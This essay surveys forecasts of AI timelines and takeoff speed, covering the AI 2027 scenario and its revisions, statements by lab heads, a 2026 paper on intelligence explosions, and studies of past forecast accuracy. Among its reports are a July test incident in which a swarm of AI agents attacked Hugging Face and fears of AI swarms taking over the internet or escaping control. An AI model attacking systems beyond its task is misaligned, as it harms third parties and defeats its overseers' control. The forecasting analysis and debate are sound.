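Like Christiano, he expected AI to have large effects before it could do everything, and he thought a takeoff of weeks was unlikely. But he thought "slow takeoff" was a misleading name for this. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. So many people who moved towards Christiano's view still expected the world to change completely within a few years.

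Predicted dates for advanced AI have also moved closer. In February 2022 Christiano gave a 25% chance that by 2040 there would be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He said an AI winning Olympiad gold might raise this to about 40%. Earlier dates create a problem for his definition, because if superintelligence arrives within a few years, weaker AI may not have time to spread through the economy and double economic output first. Some forecasters who expect this say they now predict a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving fairly smoothly until then.

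Others have argued that a slow takeoff is already under way, since AI has been speeding up programming and mathematics without matching people at everything. But Christiano predicted that the world would already be changing dramatically before superintelligence, and by late 2026 world output was growing far more slowly than 19% a year.

AI companies' revenue supports Christiano's view better. A forum contributor who expected large AI models to earn about $1 billion in 2023 proposed a test. It assumes that people who believe in a fast takeoff expect it to begin when yearly revenue is between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue has since passed $10 billion without a takeoff, which rules out three of the six steps. It rules out nothing that someone who expected revenue to pass $10 trillion first had predicted, so the evidence favours gradual takeoff by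 two to one. That is one bit of evidence, as much as Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad, but it depends on a revenue range that the contributor made up.

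## The authors of AI 2027 and their revised dates

Daniel Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013, when he thought it plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in his lifetime. He and his later co-authors define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter standard than human-level AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) collected his dated forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of machines matching people by 2040, which they read as a median of perhaps 2070. In early 2020 he raised this to 40%, or a median of perhaps 2050. By November he gave even odds that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. Part of this large shift may come from the change of question, since a point of no return is a different event from AGI.

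In August 2021, when his median was 2029, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI might develop over the next five years. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) credit it with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would write out their reasoning step by step and that developers would spend more computing power on each answer. They also credit it with predicting sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. They add that he got many things wrong, but they don't list these, so readers can't work out a success rate from their account. The successes are still impressive, especially the export controls, which nobody could have predicted just by extending a technical trend, but none of them concerns takeoff.

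Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, and by that December his median forecast was 2027. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to his 2021 story, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting competition run by the research organisation RAND, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025.

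### The takeoff in the scenario

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI models mainly to speed up its own research. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

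In AI 2027, AI makes research at the fictional company OpenBrain go 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 3 times as fast by January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which can do the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than any person. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only about four times as fast as it would without AI, because people still choose the experiments, which take time to run. In August an AI can do all the intellectual work of AI research. By September OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and in December it develops superintelligence.

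In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first estimated how long each step would take people working without AI and with a fixed amount of computing power. They then worked out how much faster each step would go with AI.

| Step | Time for people alone | Multiplier during the step | Time with AI | Step complete in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | about 5 months | August 2027 |
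| to an AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 years | 25 to 250 | about 3½ months | November 2027 |
| to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | about 2 months | December 2027 |

The times with AI are rough calculations from the authors' middle estimates, assuming that the multiplier rises by a steady percentage as the work advances. They total ten months for 118 years of human research. The authors' own simulation, which includes their uncertainty, gave a median of about a year.

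Each step would take people about five times as long as the one before, but the multiplier rises at least as quickly, so the steps get shorter. If the multiplier never rose above 25, the second step would take nine months, the third almost four years, and the whole takeoff about five years.

The authors were very unsure of the later estimates. Their 80% range for how long people alone would take to complete the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Even assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

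### Whether the speed-ups are plausible

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what it would take to make research 2,500 times faster. AIs could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each one, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. These gains multiply to 2,500, but each alone would be a remarkable achievement.

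This is a good reason to doubt the highest multipliers, but they hardly affect the length of the takeoff. If the multiplier stopped at 250, the last step would take less than five months and the whole takeoff about thirteen. The scenario depends much more on whether AI could speed up research by more than 25 times while experiments still need scarce computing power.

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought were more cautious in 2025. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 20% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, more than ten years of progress would happen in under one year. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's middle estimates, AI would do 19 years' worth of human work in the few months after that point. Some of the gap between the forecasts comes from their units. Forethought counts years of progress at the recent pace, whereas Kokotajlo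 and Lifland count years of human work on fixed hardware, which would achieve less and less as the easy ideas ran out. Both forecasts depend on whether additional research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as in Toby Ord's growth model.

### A most likely year, not a median

The most likely year for AGI to arrive can still be improbable, and it can come years before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030.

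When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his co-authors had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. He also said its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they finished, Kokotajlo's median was a year later.

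The speed of the takeoff was closer to a median for both of them. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. AI 2027 describes this pace as "roughly our median guess", though they thought the rise could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

Kokotajlo and colleagues believed what they wrote in AI 2027, though they knew it might sound far-fetched. In the printable version, they called superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible" and warned readers not to dismiss the idea as hype. They also admitted that "much of this is guesswork", and on the website they compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go.

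Many readers nonetheless took 2027 as a firm prediction. When the authors published later dates at the end of 2025, *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Lifland and colleagues complained that *Inc*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. Some newspapers had compared the authors' earlier most likely year with their new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The authors wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied making a mistake.

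The authors share the blame. They put a year in the title, called the scenario their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". Until November 2025, the introduction had no note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year, and they later admitted that they had not reported their medians very prominently.

### Later, then earlier again

The table lists the medians for AGI and for full automation of programming. In the first row, the programming milestone is the superhuman coder. From January 2026 on, it is the slightly weaker "automated coder", which exists once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

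| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, programming | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, programming | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | – | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | – | end of 2029 | – | – |
| November 2025 | – | about 2030 | – | 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | December 2030 | early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | about mid-2029 | mid-2030 | about mid-2033 |

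Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic argued that an AI that had mastered the existing tests would still have several gaps to close before it could do real engineering work. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and by November he thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

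Lifland once expected AGI much later than Kokotajlo did. In 2021, Lifland's median was about 2060, partly because he suspected that people who go into AI safety are biased towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after badly underestimating how quickly models would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He attributed a later move, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Because these forecasters influence one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

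In July 2025, Lifland moved his dates later because he had corrected mistakes in the forecasting model and because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that experienced programmers took longer when they used early-2025 AI tools. A new model then moved his dates later again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI Futures Model* that the new model put full automation of programming three to five years later than their old one did, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated programming.

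In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They relied mainly on METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They had thought this was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its tests and measured newer models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. They moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, to the approximate dates in the last row.

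Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the test result that would indicate an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. He reduced this to one year because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, the change brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift. He did not change what an automated coder must be able to do, but this part of the shift came from his impression of a model rather than a measured trend. Lifland moved his date for programming slightly further without making the same change.

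### Three ways to a similar date

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they noted that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the doubling of time horizons will speed up, which can change the predicted date enormously. The update added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes the companies' programmers.

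The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, or uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19/1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counted from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on present uplift, which is hard to measure. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, would move the date to spring 2030, while the uplift of 4 suggested by a survey of Anthropic's staff would move it to autumn 2027.

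Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the methods were not independent, because he had chosen the inputs for each by judgement. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Overall, the August forecasts were slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed by several years, and when a reader pointed out that their forecasts were not getting closer, one of them replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst". By early October they had published no newer forecast of dates. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

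The August update also changed what the dates mean. The authors had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed nobody would. From then on, all their dates would assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to test, because if the dates pass after a long pause in AI development, the authors will not necessarily have been wrong.

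Their view of takeoff changed much less than their dates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo still expected about a year between full automation of programming and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. The August model gave somewhat slower takeoffs because it included the time needed to train each new system, the sort of delay that Toby Ord's theorem concerns.

### Keeping pace with the scenario

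The authors also graded their predictions by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third of what was predicted.

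Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when they wrote the scenario. The AI Futures Project later explained that their estimate of this speedup for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year.

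The 65% score depends on how they combined the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

In August 2026 they raised the figure to roughly 70–90%. Events had sped up, but the authors had also changed the list of predictions, dropping the old ones, including the failed SWE-bench forecast, so the later range is not directly comparable with the 65%. They judged the scenario's chapter on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by the middle of the year, which apparently had not happened. Their biggest error was expecting the public to pay more attention to AI than it did.

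Through the end of 2025, time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The authors agreed with an outside critic that one of their graphs did not represent the model's typical behaviour. The critic also persuaded them to drop one of their reasons for expecting time horizons to double more quickly over time.

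Outside reviewers of the 2025 predictions were fairly positive. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the forecast about personal agents was coming true, and that the scenario had if anything understated how much programmers would use AI. One commenter objected that the predictions were made only months ahead and that few people had considered them radical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that people can agree about future test scores but disagree about when human-level AI will come, because they differ on how much the tests matter. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company.

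In one of its 2025 errors, AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the leading American company was at most about two months ahead. A smaller lead makes a local takeoff less likely, though it does not rule one out.

If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This assumes that events will follow the scenario's path more slowly, including the part where AI speeds up its own development. The predictions graded so far come from the part of the scenario that mostly extends existing trends in a straight line, and AI 2027 warned from the start that everything after 2026 was much less certain. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to say with high confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

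## Laboratory heads and former sceptics, 2012–2026

Several people with more influence over AI than the *AI 2027* team also changed their views. Some had doubted that the subject deserved attention, and others had expected human-level AI to be far off or takeoff to be slow. Most revised when they expected human-level AI, how dangerous they thought it was or which policy they favoured. Few gave a definite view of how fast AI would advance after reaching human level.

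### Karnofsky, Hinton and Bengio

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. In a post on LessWrong, he argued that the institute's account of an AI disaster depended on more separate assumptions than it appeared to, and he thought the scenario highly unlikely. He also objected that developers might build AI as a tool that works out answers for people to use, rather than an agent that acts on its own.

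In 2016 Karnofsky named the risks of advanced AI as one of three issues on which he had changed his mind. He credited, among other things, long conversations with AI researchers and safety specialists. That year he estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring about a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which he called transformative AI, within twenty years. In 2021 he put the chance at slightly more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, so his estimate for 2036 had hardly moved. He had changed his mind about whether the subject was important. His definition of transformative AI left open how long a takeoff would last.

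Karnofsky's idea of AI as a tool fitted the first chatbots, but companies then gave the same models the means to act. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used chatbots for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files.

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, said they expected advanced AI sooner than they once had. When Hinton left Google that spring, he said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had come to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a network can pool what each has learned. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might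 take a few years or a couple of decades. He had started to reconsider after seeing what ChatGPT could do.

These were changes of timeline. Hinton's reason also supports a faster takeoff, since copies that share their learning could quickly pull ahead of people, but he did not use it to estimate the speed. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI would close the gap with Albert Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years", but within about twenty. This suggests that he was not confident of an intelligence explosion before 2030.

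Paul Christiano had long been concerned about AI, but he too became more alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team at the time. His new warning is about the risk and its timing, and it is compatible with the gradual takeoff he had defended in 2018.

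### Altman

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, treated timelines and takeoff as separate questions in his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He wrote that takeoff "could be slow or fast", and that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff would be safest. He also thought that shorter timelines made a slow takeoff more likely. The usual reason is that a later breakthrough would have more spare hardware available.

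This was a preference, and it suited a company that was trying to build AGI soon. In the same post, OpenAI said it would learn by releasing less powerful versions of the technology, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". That plan depends on a slow takeoff, because a fast one would leave little time to learn from the weaker versions.

In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, Altman said that "a fast takeoff is more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*. He didn't explain why his view had changed or give a probability, so the size of the change is unknown.

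In June 2025 Altman wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". He described a fairly gradual process, with people getting used to each advance as it came. He dated the start of the takeoff to before human-level AI, so he could expect a gradual approach to that level and still think that a fast takeoff might follow.

Others have stretched the word "singularity" in the same way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Under that definition, a singularity could have begun as soon as AI made AI researchers slightly faster. Vinge had meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which is much harder to reach.

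In September 2026 Altman agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that "we need to pace the frontier", and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). This policy statement suggests that he took rapid progress seriously, but it doesn't show how long he expected a takeoff to last.

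### Amodei

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not transform the world in "seconds or days", because building hardware and conducting biological experiments take time. He thought "powerful AI", which he defined as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further, which put his earliest date about a year later than before.

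By September he was much more worried about speed. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That window ends in September 2027, but he said only that this "could" happen, so it will be hard to show that the forecast was wrong.

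Amodei had changed his view of how fast AI research was moving and what companies should do about it, but he did not withdraw his argument about physical limits. He still expected AI to take five to ten years to cure most major diseases. Expecting AI software to improve within weeks is consistent with expecting medicine and industry to change over years.

He also had a reason unrelated to takeoff for changing his policy. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he considered the models an "almost endless gold mine" for such research, so he thought extra time had become more useful.

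Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considered stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic adopted a smaller speed limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was also delaying the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks.

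A waiting period increases the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which is the quantity in Toby Ord's theorem. If no model can help build its successor for at least 60 days, this loop cannot produce a takeoff within hours or days. A 14-day wait would have much less effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

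### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and twenty co-authors published a paper on whether AI research done by AI could set off an intelligence explosion. The co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another co-author, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 and now joined a call for governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reported that Horvitz, Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity.

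In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) defined the explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This is milder than the takeoff of "weeks or hours" that Yudkowsky described in 2008. The researchers concluded that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, "and possibly all of it". They were more cautious about the explosion itself, writing that preliminary evidence suggests it could happen but that much remains uncertain.

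They gave no probability, so their co-authors may disagree considerably. Clark has given one for a related event. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. This forecast has a date and a number, so people can score it in a way they can't score the joint paper.

The paper's main argument begins with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing one by the other gives

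10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. They allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, and leading companies now employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than present systems. It also counts computing power that OpenAI uses to serve its customers, so the company would have to give up much of its business to employ them all.

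They then applied the growth model from the first section, in which progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1, where λ is the benefit of extra researchers and β is the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had estimated this ratio at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues averaged the three to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Software alone now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling after full automation would take 24% less time than the last, and AI would be progressing ten times as fast after about 17 months.

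However, λ should not be above 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work, as Chan and colleagues note. They suggest the error likely arises because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so an estimate can attribute gains from hardware to the researchers. The table shows how the result changes if λ is at most 1.

| Assumption | λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
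|---|---|---|---|---|
| estimates in the paper | 1.40 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | about 17 months |
| same ratio, λ limited to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 18% shorter | about 23 months |
| ratio of 1.2, λ limited to 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 11% shorter | about 3 years |
| λ limited to 1, same β | 1 | 1.01 | about 1% longer | never |

The ratio is easier to estimate than either exponent, because it depends on how fast progress has grown compared with the number of researchers. The middle rows are therefore more plausible than the last one, and they still show a large acceleration. But the ratio is very uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, where progress would slow down.

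All these times are counted from full automation, which no company has reached, and leave out several delays. In the paper's calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while a training run can now take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by improving one model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues said they had no direct evidence on how much lengthy processes would slow research.

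They called the evidence on computing power mixed. The available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if researchers must run ever larger experiments to learn what works in the largest models, but it might if small experiments are a good enough guide. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may still depend on slow experiments.

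Olson's (2026) newspaper article was somewhat less careful than the paper it covered. Its headline was *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, but Chan and colleagues had written that the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins. By their account, AI already does major parts of AI research, so it can help to improve itself for some time without an explosion.

### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

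Chan and colleagues relied partly on figures from Anthropic. The company reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

The share sounds more dramatic than its likely effect on speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go

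1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The result is the same if people did as much as before and Claude's 26% was all extra work. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people must check what it does and the extra work may matter less. A speed-up of this size fits with Anthropic's finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its progress.

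The amount of code written is an even poorer guide to progress. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted. If AI progress had also become eight times as fast, a year's work would take about six weeks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI models' success on tests may not make people more productive at real work, and note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

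Economists have tried to measure the feedback more directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or computing power, and judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough. Chan and colleagues accepted this finding but thought newer systems were probably approaching the threshold. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, saw less evidence of movement towards it and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

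These findings do not fit easily with Amodei's claim that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. In the same month, Clark and his co-authors described the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", and an intelligence explosion as a change from that pattern. Amodei may have seen internal results that others had not, and a recent acceleration might not yet show up in published data. But he gives no figure in his essay's opening argument for how much faster progress had become, so outsiders cannot easily check his claim.

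Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see its models. Fortune noted that the company published its June warning about self-improving AI as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A warning that a product may soon improve itself can also attract investors. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company's call to slow down was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". When Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period in November, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8%, according to Parekh.

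A company with a commercial interest can still be sincere, since giving up six weeks of training is a real sacrifice. But Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are more useful as evidence than the companies' own, because neither man works for a leading AI company. Four of the paper's 22 authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Karnofsky, once an outside critic, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president.

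Independent authors still rely on the companies for most of the data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the evidence on automated AI research depended almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how fast their systems are improving and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Economists need that breakdown to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

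## How accurate AI forecasts have been as a group

Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo are well known partly because their forecasts were striking, so their mistakes may not be typical. To judge forecasters as a group, researchers have collected published predictions of dates and surveyed many AI specialists. Nearly all of this evidence is about timelines.

### Ninety-five published dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year they gave a 50% chance if they gave probabilities, and the median if a source reported several experts' answers. If someone gave a date only for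 superintelligence, or for AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

The forecast dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding the few dates beyond 2100. But more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. This fits an old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A date that close makes the forecaster's work seem important, but nobody can prove him wrong during his career.

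Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law.

A forecast can stay twenty years away without being biased. If human-level AI depends on a breakthrough that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year, whatever happened before, the median date is always twenty years ahead, and it is rational to say so every year. But the chance of waiting sixty years without success is only one in eight, so someone who had said "twenty years" since the early 1960s should have begun to suspect that the yearly chance was lower.

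Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. They counted 62 forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert, and reported that 34% of the expert forecasts and 39% of the non-expert ones predicted AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. As a result, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures.

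| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| futurists | 47% | 20% |
| others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups clearly differ, and people who work on general AI expect it soonest. They may know more than others, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed soon. We can't tell which from the figures, because they show what each group expected but not how accurate its forecasts were.

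Fifteen of the 95 predicted dates had passed by 2012 without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala found that these failed forecasts looked much like the ones still open, and concluded that the newer ones probably suffered from the same errors. The failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its date can turn out to be too early but never too late, so the record will always make forecasters look too optimistic. A 1970 forecast of AI in 1990 had failed by 2012, but a 1970 forecast of AI in 2090 could not have failed yet, even if it was badly reasoned.

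Reducing each forecast to one year also discards what we need to judge calibration. Good's 1959 forecast had a range and a condition attached, and both are lost when it is recorded as "1979". AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* argues that many of the predicted dates must be wrong, since they differ by as much as a century, but that the whole distribution could still be a reasonable guide to how uncertain we should be.

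### Why expertise may not help

Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to distrust expert timelines, and their spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. Psychologists have found that experts do well at tasks that they repeat often, that can be broken into parts, and that soon show them whether they were right. Weather forecasters, for example, can check their forecasts the next day. Nobody has predicted the arrival of human-level AI many times and learned the result each time.

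Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can often predict how long a project will take if it needs only known kinds of work. Moore's law was predictable because it averaged the efforts of many engineers. New ideas are much harder to predict, which is why mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who rely on computer prices treat AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasters often failed to show that no new insight was needed.

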